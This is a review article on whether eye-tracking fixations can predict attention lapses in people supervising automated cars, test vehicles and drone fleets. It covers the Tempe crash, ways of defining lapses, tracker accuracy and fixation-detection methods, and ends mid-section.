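# Eye-Tracking Fixations as Predictors of Attention Lapses in People Who Supervise Autonomous Vehicles

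## How people supervise automated vehicles and what an eye tracker records

An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking, usually from camera images of the eyes. Researchers use eye trackers to study people who supervise automated vehicles, and carmakers build simpler versions into their cars. Both hope that a record of gaze will distinguish a supervisor who has stopped paying attention from one who is watching closely, preferably before anything goes wrong. The two look much alike to a casual observer because both sit still while the vehicle drives.

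Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave it a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, a computer runs the control loop by itself, through its own sensors and actuators, while a person sets the starting conditions, monitors, and makes occasional adjustments. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data from the process for display and turn the person's commands into detailed actions. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience, and eye tracking is relevant mostly to monitoring.

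### Three supervisory jobs

The most familiar supervisor is the ordinary driver of a car with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. SAE Update (2022), a magazine of the engineering society that defines the levels, described such systems as typically working on motorway-like roads, in free-flowing traffic and fair weather. Some newer ones, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, also handle town streets. According to the society's wording, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces for the public, the person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals" and must "constantly supervise" the system.

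A safety operator is paid to do much the same thing in a test vehicle whose developer expects it to make mistakes. The best-documented failure in this job happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car that Uber was developing killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. About 6 seconds before impact, the operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked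 up with about 1 second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Other supervisors watch several vehicles at once. The *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has been in force since August and allows one remote pilot at the company Manna Drone Delivery to operate up to ten drones. The pilot's screen must show each drone's altitude, position, speed, battery condition and signal strength, and must alert the pilot to problems such as a drone leaving its permitted area. The FAA's earlier *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed one pilot at the company Wing to operate up to fifty drones, but only in places closed to everyone not taking part. These legal limits don't show how many vehicles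 a person can actually keep track of. In a simulated search-and-rescue task in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), teams did best with four to six vehicles per operator and somewhat worse with eight, partly because operators sent out more vehicles than they could look after.

Companies that run driverless cars mostly do not assign one person to watch many vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents do not continuously monitor the cars. They respond when a car requests information, and the car may reject their advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found broadly the same arrangement at seven companies, though Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.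 All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a shift agents spend actively working and how much they spend waiting. This matters for eye tracking because an agent's gaze means something different in each state.

### Why failures are rare and why that matters

People in all these jobs rarely need to step in. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, compared supervising a car with the classic laboratory tasks in which people's attention fades over time, and found the same features in both: long, monotonous stretches with rare signals that come at unpredictable times and places and need a quick response. Reliable automation makes the problem worse. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes how people supervise diligently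 for a fairly short period, then become complacent, trusting the system too much and reacting more slowly when it errs.

People can miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even if they aren't bored. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five online experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In four of the experiments, hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and in 4% in another. Participants missed far more hazards in the 4% session, and their miss rate was at least twice as high even for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards. The effect shrank when participants got no feedback on their answers, and watching brief clips on a computer is very different from spending an hour behind the wheel of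 a car that drives itself. Rarity probably also increases misses on the road, but the factor of two shouldn't be assumed to apply there.

The effect seems to have at least two mechanisms. Song and Wolfe attribute it largely to a change in how people decide. When hazards are rare, people need a scene to look more dangerous before they call it a hazard, but their gaze need not change. Baggage-screening studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare, which an eye tracker can record.

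### Why researchers turn to gaze

In an ordinary car, steering and pedal movements provide a continuous record of how engaged the driver is. Automation removes most of this record, but Cabrall observes that video of the eyes is still usable when the hands and feet are idle. Researchers can instead pause a simulation and ask what was on the road (a freeze probe), but this interrupts the task they are studying and cannot be done in traffic. They can also wait for supervisors to miss real hazards, but this yields very few cases and identifies each one too late to help.

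Gaze data have none of these drawbacks. They arrive continuously, often a hundred or more times a second, without interrupting the supervisor, and they are available before a failure. The Tempe recordings show that signs of inattention can appear before a crash. The test car had an inward-facing camera but no eye tracker. The NTSB established from the video that the operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. Anyone watching live would have had reason to worry well before the crash, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings even afterwards, although it was able to.

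The same recordings also show a limit of using gaze to predict failures. The operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. It came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of the same avenue, and nothing happened. A long look away raises the risk, but whether it ends in a failure depends on what is on the road at the time, which a camera pointed at the driver doesn't record.

### What the eyes do

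Human vision is sharp only in the middle of the visual field. The fovea, the zone of greatest sharpness, is 2 degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*). A slightly less sharp zone surrounds it and extends to 5 degrees across. The visual field spans over 200 degrees from side to side, and more than 95% of it is peripheral vision.

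People move their eyes to see detail. The gaze stays on about the same place for a few tenths of a second, which is a fixation, and then jumps to the next place, which is a saccade. The brain takes in little during a saccade. The eyes can also follow a moving object smoothly. A glance is one or more fixations in a row on the same area, so a two-second glance at a phone may contain half a dozen fixations. These categories come from laboratories where the head stays still, and they are harder to tell apart on the road. *Neurobehavioural signatures in race car driving*, a case study that used eye-tracking glasses, abandoned the conventional definitions because a driver who keeps looking at one spot on a moving road makes both smooth eye movements and small jumps.

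Peripheral vision is coarse, but it picks up motion, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane with peripheral vision alone. When they rely on it, though, they are slow to respond if the car ahead brakes. Peripheral vision is particularly weak in cluttered scenes, where a driver may detect a group of pedestrians waiting at the kerb, and even which way they are facing, without being able to identify them.

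Finally, attention can move without the eyes. A person can look at the car ahead while concentrating on a cyclist at the edge of view or on a conversation. Psychologists call this covert attention, and eye trackers cannot measure it directly.

Eye-tracking research assumes that people attend to what they look at and neglect what they don't. This is a reasonable rule of thumb because people need the fovea to see detail, moving the eyes takes almost no effort, and gaze and attention usually coincide. The rule is much less reliable for any single fixation, and a warning system in a car may have only a few fixations to work with.

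### A pedestrian at the kerb, and the chain of inference

In an invented example, a car with Level 2 automation is travelling at 50 km/h along a town street. A pedestrian who may step out is standing at the kerb 50 m ahead, 3.6 seconds away at that speed. A parked car is just beyond her, and a billboard is behind her. The driver's phone is in the centre console.

Suppose the pedestrian stands 3 m to the right of the driver's line of travel. If the driver is looking straight ahead, the pedestrian is about 3.4 degrees off centre, just outside the zone of good detail, and the near edge of the parked car may be less than a degree from the pedestrian. When the driver is 20 m away, the pedestrian is more than 8 degrees off centre. The phone is perhaps 30 degrees below the road ahead, so the pedestrian is far out in the driver's peripheral vision when the driver is reading it.

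If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car takes about 35 m to stop. That leaves 15 m of the 50 m, or 1.1 seconds, to spare. If the pedestrian steps out and the automation fails to brake, a driver who begins a two-second glance at the phone at the 50 m mark will look up too late to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

Now suppose that a tracker records the driver looking towards the pedestrian. To get from there to the conclusion that the driver will respond to her, an analyst has to go through this chain:

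camera image → gaze direction → fixation → object → attention → awareness → response

Each arrow is a separate inference, and each can fail.

| Arrow | What the analyst concludes | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image to gaze direction | The eyes point about 3 degrees to the right | Glare or poor calibration shifts the estimate |
| Gaze direction to fixation | The gaze rested there for 0.3 seconds | The eyes were following something that moved |
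| Fixation to object | The driver looked at the pedestrian | The driver looked at the parked car beside her |
| Object to attention | The driver was attending to the pedestrian | The driver was thinking about a message on the phone |
| Attention to awareness | The driver knows that someone may step out | The driver noticed a figure, but not that she was about to cross |
| Awareness to response | The driver will brake if necessary | The driver expects the car to brake |

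Better equipment helps with the first three arrows, where the problem is mainly measurement error, but does little for the other three. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, stress that eye trackers measure only the direction of gaze, and that people do not process everything they look at. Drivers sometimes look at a hazard and fail to respond. The step from object to attention can also go wrong when the driver is doing everything right. In one of their examples, a driver glances over the shoulder to check for overtaking traffic with peripheral vision, and the fixation happens to land on the guardrail. An analyst who codes the object will correctly record "guardrail" but miss that the driver was checking for traffic.

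Even when the tracker is highly accurate, the conclusion about the driver can be unreliable because it depends on all six inferences in the chain. If each inference held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53% of the time. These figures are made up, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic, but they illustrate how small uncertainties accumulate.

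A missing fixation also doesn't reliably show that a driver failed to notice something. A driver who never looks directly at the pedestrian may still have noticed her in peripheral vision while reading the billboard. The eye tracker would record the same data for a driver who had no idea she was there. Ahlström and colleagues point out that no method yet directly measures what drivers notice in peripheral vision in real traffic.

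## Choosing what counts as a lapse

To test whether gaze predicts attention lapses, researchers need a way to identify lapses without using gaze. Otherwise, they are only checking one gaze measurement against another. Such a method is hard to find because nobody can observe attention directly. Outside a laboratory, it is also difficult to measure in real time what people know about their surroundings, as *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) acknowledges.

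### Not looking, not noticing and not acting

Suppose that the pedestrian at the kerb steps out, the automation fails to brake, and the driver does nothing until it is too late. At least three different things could have gone wrong:

- **The driver did not look.** He was reading his phone, and his eyes never went near her.
- **The driver looked but did not notice.** His gaze rested on her for 0.3 seconds while he was thinking about a message, and he took in nothing about her.
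- **The driver noticed but did not act.** He saw her step out and waited for the car to brake.

The car's speed and braking record could be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An alert that directs a driver's eyes back to the road could help one who is reading his phone, but it would do little for one who is already looking at the pedestrian. A driver who is waiting for the car to brake needs a better understanding of what the car can't do.

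An attention lapse is a period in which a supervisor fails to take in information that the task requires. Looking without noticing is always a lapse. Failing to look usually leads to one, but a supervisor who notices a pedestrian in peripheral vision, without ever fixating on her, has not had a lapse. Noticing without acting is a different kind of failure, because the supervisor had the information and went wrong in the decision or the movement. Some cases are borderline. A supervisor who sees the pedestrian but misses that she is turning towards the road has had a lapse about the turn. If he saw her turn but wrongly expected her to wait, he made an error of judgement.

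A working group of researchers and carmakers used a compatible definition of inattention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, describe it as a mismatch between the attention a driver gives to various activities and the attention that safe driving demands. On this view, a two-second look at a phone can be harmless on an empty road but a serious lapse 50 m from a pedestrian.

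### States that make lapses more likely

A lapse is a failure to notice something specific, such as a pedestrian. Distraction, mind wandering and drowsiness are states of the supervisor. A distracted supervisor is attending to a competing activity, such as a phone call. A supervisor whose mind is wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task, often with his eyes still on the road. A drowsy supervisor is struggling to stay awake. All three states make lapses more likely, but a supervisor can notice a pedestrian while daydreaming or miss one while alert.

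Complacency means monitoring a system too little because one trusts it more than it deserves. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments and concludes that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. It can lead to any of the three failures: a complacent driver may pick up his phone, glance at the road without taking much in, or see the pedestrian and leave the braking to the car. Calling someone complacent also requires a standard for how much checking the system deserves. A supervisor who rarely checks a machine that almost never fails may be dividing his attention sensibly, even if he misses a failure.

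Writers have used "out of the loop" to mean either that a person no longer physically controls the vehicle or that they have stopped monitoring. The first sense would put every driver using Level 2 automation out of the loop all the time. Merat and colleagues proposed definitions that separate control from monitoring. Drivers are *in the loop* when they control the vehicle and monitor the situation, *on the loop* when they only monitor it, and *out of the loop* when they don't monitor it, whether or not their hands are on the wheel. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be on the loop. Monitoring here includes understanding how the situation will develop, and the three terms mark regions of a continuum. A driver can be on the loop for most of a journey and still have a lapse of attention to one pedestrian.

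### Responses and crashes

The most natural outcome measure is whether the supervisor brakes or steers, and how soon. Researchers can record this in real cars without interrupting the task. It picks up all three failures but doesn't distinguish among them, and a slow response may only mean that the driver's foot was far from the pedal. Merat and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure monitoring as well before concluding that a driver was out of the loop.

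A person supervising an autonomous vehicle, unlike an ordinary driver, can be right to do nothing when a hazard appears. If the automation brakes for a pedestrian, the supervisor's inaction looks the same whether he was watching her closely or had no idea she was there. A missing response can reveal a lapse only when the automation fails. Researchers therefore have to stage failures, and a participant who has experienced one is likely to watch for the next.

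A crash in a staged event, in a simulator or with a soft target on a test track, is the outcome closest to the harm everyone wants to prevent, but it is a cruder measure of attention than response time. Suppose the pedestrian in the example steps out when the car is 50 m away. At 50 km/h, with the braking assumed earlier, the driver has about 2.6 seconds before he must start to brake. If he starts at 2.5 seconds, the car stops just short of her, but if he starts at 2.7 seconds, it hits her. An analyst who counts only crashes would put drivers with these two nearly equal response times in different groups, and would group the one who took 2.5 seconds with a driver who reacted in less than 1.

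### Freeze probes

Freeze probes test what supervisors know, whatever they go on to do about it. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next, and SAGAT has questions on all three. Endsley, in *Direct Measurement of Situation Awareness in Simulations of Dynamic Systems*, who developed the technique, recommends the following procedure:

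1. The researchers work out everything that the operator needs to know and write questions about it. Participants practise with three to five freezes.
2. The simulation freezes at a random moment and the displays go blank. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes or within a minute of another.
3. The participant answers a random selection of the questions, guessing when unsure. After a fixed time, such as two minutes, the simulation resumes even if some questions remain.
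4. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment. An answer is correct if it is close enough, for example within 10 miles per hour of the true speed, and a question left unanswered counts as wrong.

The freezes come at random times with random questions because people prepare for tests they can predict. If every freeze came with a question about pedestrians, participants would look for pedestrians for the rest of the drive.

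In the running example, a researcher might freeze the drive 30 m before the pedestrian and ask whether anyone was at the kerb, which way they were facing and whether they were about to cross. A wrong answer suggests that the driver did not look or looked without noticing. The method can't catch a driver who notices and then fails to act, because the drive stops before the driver could act. Researchers also have to allow for guessing. Collier and Folleso's *SACRI* adapted the technique for nuclear control rooms and counted false alarms as well as misses, so that an operator who reported changes everywhere would not get a high score.

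Researchers disagree about how much the freezes disturb people. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions, some with a freeze, some in which they expected a freeze that never came, and some with neither. Their kills and losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions. But six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) cites another experiment in which interruptions did make performance worse. De Winter and colleagues also doubt that people remember a situation long enough to report it. In one study they describe, people took 14 seconds to report where other cars had been and forgot some of the positions in that time, whereas Endsley found no problem with memory in freezes of five or six minutes. They may both be right, since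 the positions of cars change constantly and other facts about a situation stay true for longer.

De Winter and colleagues also object that operators don't memorise what they can look up on a display. This applies particularly to people who supervise several drones. In a planning experiment that the paper cites, SAGAT scores fell as teams got richer communication tools, apparently because people needed to remember less. A drone pilot who can't recall the seventh drone's battery level might have found it in half a second if the experimenter hadn't blanked the screen.

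*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found more extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT than for other measures of situation awareness. It also found concerns about how practical SAGAT is.

The main drawback of using freezes to test a gaze predictor is that each one covers so little of the drive. Endsley recommends collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design under comparison, which is feasible when comparing two displays. But a lapse predictor has to be right about particular moments, and three freezes in a 25-minute drive leave nearly all of it unlabelled.

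### Recognition tests, button presses and questions about thoughts

A recognition test takes place after the drive, so it doesn't interrupt it. The researcher shows the participant pictures of objects and asks which ones were on the route. Some of the pictures must show objects that were not there, because otherwise a participant who said yes to everything would get a perfect score. A participant who fails to recognise a pedestrian may not have looked at her or may not have noticed her, but he may also have noticed her, responded correctly and forgotten her before the test.

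Button presses are much better at showing when a person noticed something. Participants press a button when they detect a hazard or a change, as in the monitoring experiment by de Winter and colleagues, where people pressed the space bar when a dial's pointer crossed a threshold. A missing press usually means that the person did not look or did not notice, though they may have noticed and neglected to press. However, the extra task tells people what to search for, so a driver told to press for every pedestrian will probably notice more pedestrians than on an ordinary trip. A prompt press also doesn't show that the driver would have braked.

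Researchers can also interrupt participants at intervals to ask what they were thinking about. The answers help identify mind wandering, which may not be visible in behaviour until something goes wrong. But they don't show whether a participant missed anything, so on their own they can't detect any of the three failures. Their accuracy also depends on participants' honesty and insight into their own thoughts, and each question reminds participants to concentrate.

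These measures are not interchangeable. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that situation awareness was only moderately related to task performance. A system that predicts answers to freeze probes may therefore not predict who will brake. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed seventeen measures for use in military and emergency command, found none adequate alone, and recommended combining several. A driving simulator study can do something similar by freezing some encounters with the pedestrian to ask drivers what they know, and recording how drivers respond in matched encounters that run without interruption.

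### When the definition already contains the answer

The easiest way to label lapses is to define a lapse as any period of more than, say, two seconds with the eyes off the road. A program given gaze data can then "predict" lapses almost perfectly, because it only has to apply the definition.

A program's accuracy at detecting lapses depends on how a lapse is defined. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drivers pass a pedestrian, and 100 of them are looking at their phones. Thirty of those 100 fail to notice her, as do 20 of the 900 who have their eyes on the road. A program that correctly identifies which drivers are looking at their phones is 100% accurate if a lapse means looking at the phone. If a lapse means failing to notice the pedestrian, the same program catches 30 of the 50 lapses, raises 70 false alarms, and misses the 20 drivers who seemed to be watching the road.

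A carmaker may have good reasons to limit how long drivers look away, just as a speed limit makes sense even though most speeding drivers don't crash. Forecasting that a driver is about to look away is also a real prediction, but only of gaze. Neither the limit nor the forecast is evidence that a system can detect when a driver has missed information.

Less obvious versions of the problem are common. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) treats identifying the object a driver is looking at as identifying what the driver is paying attention to, which rules out looking without noticing by definition. For *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024), an observer picked the most relevant vehicle from the road video and then, with the driver's gaze visible, marked when the driver was attending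 to it. A program that reproduces these labels has learned how an observer interprets gaze. That may be useful, but nobody checked the labels with the driver.

The problem can also arise without an eye tracker. De Winter and colleagues discuss a correlation of 0.56 between answers to freeze probes and scores on a hazard anticipation test. They find this unsurprising because asking people what will happen next is close to asking them to anticipate hazards.

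*Will You Be Aware?* (2025) avoids circularity by labelling awareness without using gaze, so any relationship between the two was not built into the label. Participants performed resuscitation with an augmented-reality headset while incidents occurred around them. The researchers labelled a participant's awareness as good only if the person had perceived the incident, understood it, and given a sensible account of what to do that matched their observed behaviour.

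### Warnings that people looked at and did not record

One experiment on air traffic control contains both a circular result and an informative one. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025), 26 postgraduate students watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic. Their main task was to count aircraft, but they also had to record the type of each warning that appeared. Each student saw 189 warnings, one at a time, for 10 seconds each.

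The researchers labeled the failures by comparing the students' gaze with their records. In 328 cases, the student never fixated on the warning, which they called ordinary blindness. In 109 cases, the student fixated on the warning but did not record it, which they called looking but failing to see. In another 95 cases, labeled misinterpretations, the student fixated on the warning but recorded the wrong type.

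The data don't fully justify the label "failing to see", because a student might have noticed a warning but not recorded it, which would be a failure to act. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by telling students to report every warning they perceived and by providing an "others" button for types they had forgotten. But cases given this label were more common when one warning immediately followed another. The students' attention could have been overloaded, or some of them could still have been busy with the previous warning.

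Li and colleagues then trained several programs to sort cases into the three failures and correct detections. The best program used gaze measures plus whether warnings came back to back, and reached 80% precision, meaning about 80% of the labels it assigned were right. With gaze measures alone, the best precision was 74%. Precision reached 100% for warnings that students never fixated on, but only because the inputs included the number of fixations on the warning, which defines that failure.

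The number of fixations on a warning and the total time spent fixating on it did not differ significantly between warnings that students looked at but did not record and those they recorded correctly. Counting fixations would therefore not have revealed which of these warnings the students had missed. Students who failed to record a warning tended to look at it later and made smaller eye movements while it was on the screen. The size of their right pupil also differed, but the size of their left pupil did not differ significantly. No single gaze measure separated misinterpretations from correct detections.

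The finding about smaller eye movements may partly reflect the act of recording a warning. The researchers analysed eye movements up to the moment a student recorded a warning, or over the full 10 seconds if the student recorded nothing. The buttons for recording were in a different part of the screen, so recording a warning probably involved a large eye movement that a student who recorded nothing had no reason to make. A system trying to predict the student's response would not yet have data on that movement. The 80% figure also needs caution because it comes from a sample with roughly equal numbers of all four outcomes. The students saw about 4,900 warnings and the researchers counted 532 failures, so a system in use would encounter far more successes than failures and have many more chances to raise false alarms.

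The right outcome measure depends on what a predictor is for:

| Purpose | Outcome measure |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a supervisor will intervene in time | Response time when the automation fails in a staged event |
| Estimate how often failures would cause harm | Crashes in staged events |
| Estimate what a supervisor knows at a given moment | Freeze probes at random times |
| Find out when a supervisor notices something | Button presses, with false presses counted |
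| Check what a supervisor noticed without interrupting | Recognition test with decoys, soon afterwards |
| Detect mind wandering | Questions about current thoughts |
| Separate not noticing from not acting | Freeze probes and response times in matched events |

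## From eye images to fixations on particular objects

To predict any outcome from gaze data, researchers need to know which objects the supervisor looked at. In a moving car, the error in estimated gaze direction alone is often larger than the object.

### Glasses, desk-mounted trackers and cabin cameras

Desk-mounted trackers stand below a screen or on a dashboard. They usually shine near-infrared light at the eyes and film the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. The pupil moves relative to the reflection when the eye turns, but both move together when the head shifts slightly, so software can tell eye movements from head movements. Eye-tracking glasses film the eyes from close up, and another camera on the frame films the scene in front of the wearer. Cabin cameras film the driver's whole face, and in recent systems a neural network estimates gaze direction from the image.

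With the head held still, desk-mounted trackers and glasses are about equally accurate. In *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon*, Alecka, Serpa and colleagues (2026) had 46 young adults rest their chins 65 cm from a monitor and look at 13 points. The mean error was 1.23 degrees for the desk-mounted tracker and 1.41 degrees for the glasses, though the glasses did better on a white background. Manuals typically list an error of about 0.5 degrees. The researchers repeated any calibration of the desk-mounted tracker that left a mean error above 0.5 degrees, so a good calibration evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate recording. At 65 cm, an error of 1.23 degrees is about 1.4 cm on the screen. That is accurate enough to tell which large panel a drone pilot is looking at, but not which of two small icons side by side.

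Tracking gaze is harder during driving because people move. Eye-tracking glasses slip when the wearer talks or pushes them up, and *The impact of slippage on the data quality of head-worn eye trackers* cites evidence that slippage is the main reason accuracy deteriorates in long recordings. In the test-track study *Humans use Optokinetic Eye Movements to Track Waypoints for Steering*, researchers calibrated the glasses by having drivers move their heads while looking at a target about 7 m ahead of the car. They recalibrated when the glasses seemed to have shifted, and aimed for an error below 2 degrees in the central region. Fixed trackers do not slip, but they are less accurate towards the sides. In the driving simulator of *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, a four-camera tracker had an error of 1.2 degrees on the central screen and 2.1 degrees on the outer ones.

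Cabin cameras are much less accurate unless someone calibrates them for the individual driver. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network on three public collections of face pictures. Its mean error was about 4 degrees on two of them and 10.5 degrees on the third, which includes pictures taken outdoors. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on another, the error ranged from 7 to 24 degrees. To calibrate it for individuals, they had nine people each look at 25 points on a simulator screen and fitted a formula to each person's data, which cut the error to 0.38 degrees. But these people sat in nearly the same position throughout, and the researchers have not yet tested whether a calibration still works after the camera set-up changes.

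The pedestrian at the kerb, 50 m ahead, is about 0.5 m wide, so she spans 0.6 degrees. At that distance, an error of 4 degrees displaces the gaze point by about 3.5 m, seven times her width. She stands 3 m to the right of the driver's line of travel, so a 4-degree error to the left would move the gaze point from her to the road straight ahead.

| Equipment and conditions | Mean error | Displacement at 50 m |
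|---|---|---|
| Cabin camera, calibrated for the person, simulator screen (Cao and colleagues) | 0.38° | 0.3 m |
| Desk-mounted tracker, chin rest (Alecka and colleagues) | 1.23° | 1.1 m |
| Glasses, chin rest (Alecka and colleagues) | 1.41° | 1.2 m |
| Simulator tracker, outer screens (*Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*) | 2.1° | 1.8 m |
| Cabin camera, no personal calibration (Cao and colleagues) | 4.1° to 10.5° | 3.5 to 9.3 m |

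Even an error of 1.2 degrees exceeds half the pedestrian's width until the car is about 12 m away, and by then the driver can no longer stop. Collecting more samples helps only partly, because much of the error tends to be in the same direction from one sample to the next. A single average error can also hide large differences between directions and people, so *Analyzing Gaze During Driving* maps the errors at different gaze angles separately for each participant.

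The choice of eye tracker depends on practicality as well as accuracy. Glasses suit experiments in which a researcher fits and checks them, but few people would wear them on every journey. Desk-mounted trackers suit remote pilots, who sit in front of the same screens for a whole shift. Production cars use cabin cameras because they require nothing of the driver, although carmakers can't expect each owner to calibrate the camera by looking at 25 dots before setting off.

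### Detecting fixations

A tracker produces a list of gaze directions, often 60 to 250 a second. The usual way to find fixations in this list is to separate them by speed from saccades, the quick jumps between them. *Saliency-Aware Subtle Augmentation Improves Human Visual Search Performance in VR* used a typical version of this velocity-threshold method:

1. Compute the speed of the gaze between neighbouring samples. If the gaze moves by Δφ degrees horizontally and Δθ vertically in a time Δt, the speed is √(Δφ² + Δθ²) / Δt.
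2. Smooth the data with a running average over three samples, or about 25 milliseconds.
3. Label samples slower than 60 degrees per second as fixation and faster ones as saccade.
4. Merge two fixations if they are less than 75 milliseconds and less than 1 degree apart.
5. Discard any fixation shorter than 60 milliseconds.

The speed threshold has to be high enough to exclude noise and low enough to detect small saccades. At 120 samples a second, neighbouring samples are 8.3 milliseconds apart, so before smoothing, an error of a quarter of a degree in one sample looks like movement at 30 degrees per second. If the threshold were 30, that error would be enough to split a fixation in two. With a threshold of 100, the program would miss some small saccades and join fixations on neighbouring objects. *Identification of fixations and saccades in eye-tracking data using adaptive threshold-based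 method* (2025) found that the accuracy of fixed speed thresholds fell below 20% when the data were very noisy. Another method, which detects fixations from samples that lie close together and adapts its limit to the data, stayed above 81% but was worse at identifying saccades.

The number of fixations also depends on the minimum duration, which published studies have set anywhere from 40 to 230 milliseconds. Suppose the driver looks at the pedestrian for 300 milliseconds and the tracker loses 20 milliseconds in the middle, leaving two pieces of 140 milliseconds each. A program that merges neighbouring pieces will report one fixation. Without merging, it will report two if the minimum is 60 milliseconds and none if it is 230. *Introducing the kollaR package* warns that a group with more lost data can appear to make more fixations for this reason alone. This could bias comparisons of drowsy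 and alert drivers, because drooping eyelids can make the tracker lose data.

These clean-up rules can matter more than the detection method. Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, ran seven methods on recordings of eight people looking at photographs. The methods' agreement averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.93 after the researchers removed saccades smaller than 1 degree and then fixations shorter than 60 milliseconds. On noisier data from people who kept moving their heads, the same rules worked only after the researchers cut out the worst stretches. High agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right, and Hooge and colleagues doubt that an objectively correct answer exists.

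If the driver looks from the pedestrian to the near edge of the parked car, the 1-degree rule may delete the saccade and merge two fixations on different objects into one. Few trackers are accurate enough in a car to separate the two objects anyway, but an analyst can't tell from the merged record that anything is missing.

### Eyes that follow moving objects

People in a moving car usually have to move their eyes to keep looking at an object. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian drifts across the driver's view at about 1 degree per second when she is 50 m away, 6 degrees per second at 20 m, and 70 degrees per second at 5 m. If the driver's eyes follow her, a velocity threshold of 60 degrees per second still classes this as a fixation until the last few metres. A method that requires the samples to lie within 1 degree of each other fails sooner, because the eyes turn about 2.2 degrees during a 0.3-second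 look that begins at 20 m.

Eye-tracking glasses also have a problem with head movement, because they measure the eyes relative to the head. When a driver turns his head while looking at something, his eyes rotate the other way to stay on it. These compensating movements can reach 800 degrees per second, as fast as a saccade (Drews and Dierkes, 2024, *Strategies for enhancing automatic fixation detection in head-mounted eye tracking*), so a simple speed threshold would classify a steady look during a fast head turn as a saccade and discard it.

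One remedy is to raise the velocity threshold. *Measuring Teachers' Visual Expertise Using the Gaze Relational Index* (2023) cites a finding that 90 to 100 degrees per second works best for eye-tracking glasses when the head moves and nothing corrects for it. Drews and Dierkes instead estimate how the picture from the forward camera shifts as the head turns, subtract that movement from the gaze, and raise the threshold when the picture moves a lot. This improved fixation detection in short recordings of people driving, shopping and walking. They count any period in which the eyes hold a target steady on the retina as a fixation, whether or not the eyes are moving. That definition suits the study of supervisors, since a driver who follows a pedestrian with his eyes is looking at her the whole time. But an analyst then has to match gaze to objects frame by frame, rather than average the gaze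 position over the fixation and compare it with a single video frame.

### Matching the gaze to an object

To match gaze to objects, the analyst first has to place both in the same picture. This takes some work with eye-tracking glasses because their forward camera turns with the head. In *TransGaze-Object*, Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) stuck printed markers to a car's windows, used them to transfer each gaze point to a fixed reference picture, and then converted that point to a dashboard camera's view. Such a conversion can't be exact at every distance. If the driver's eyes and the camera are 0.4 m apart, their directions to the same object differ by about 0.5 degrees at 50 m but 2.3 degrees at 10 m.

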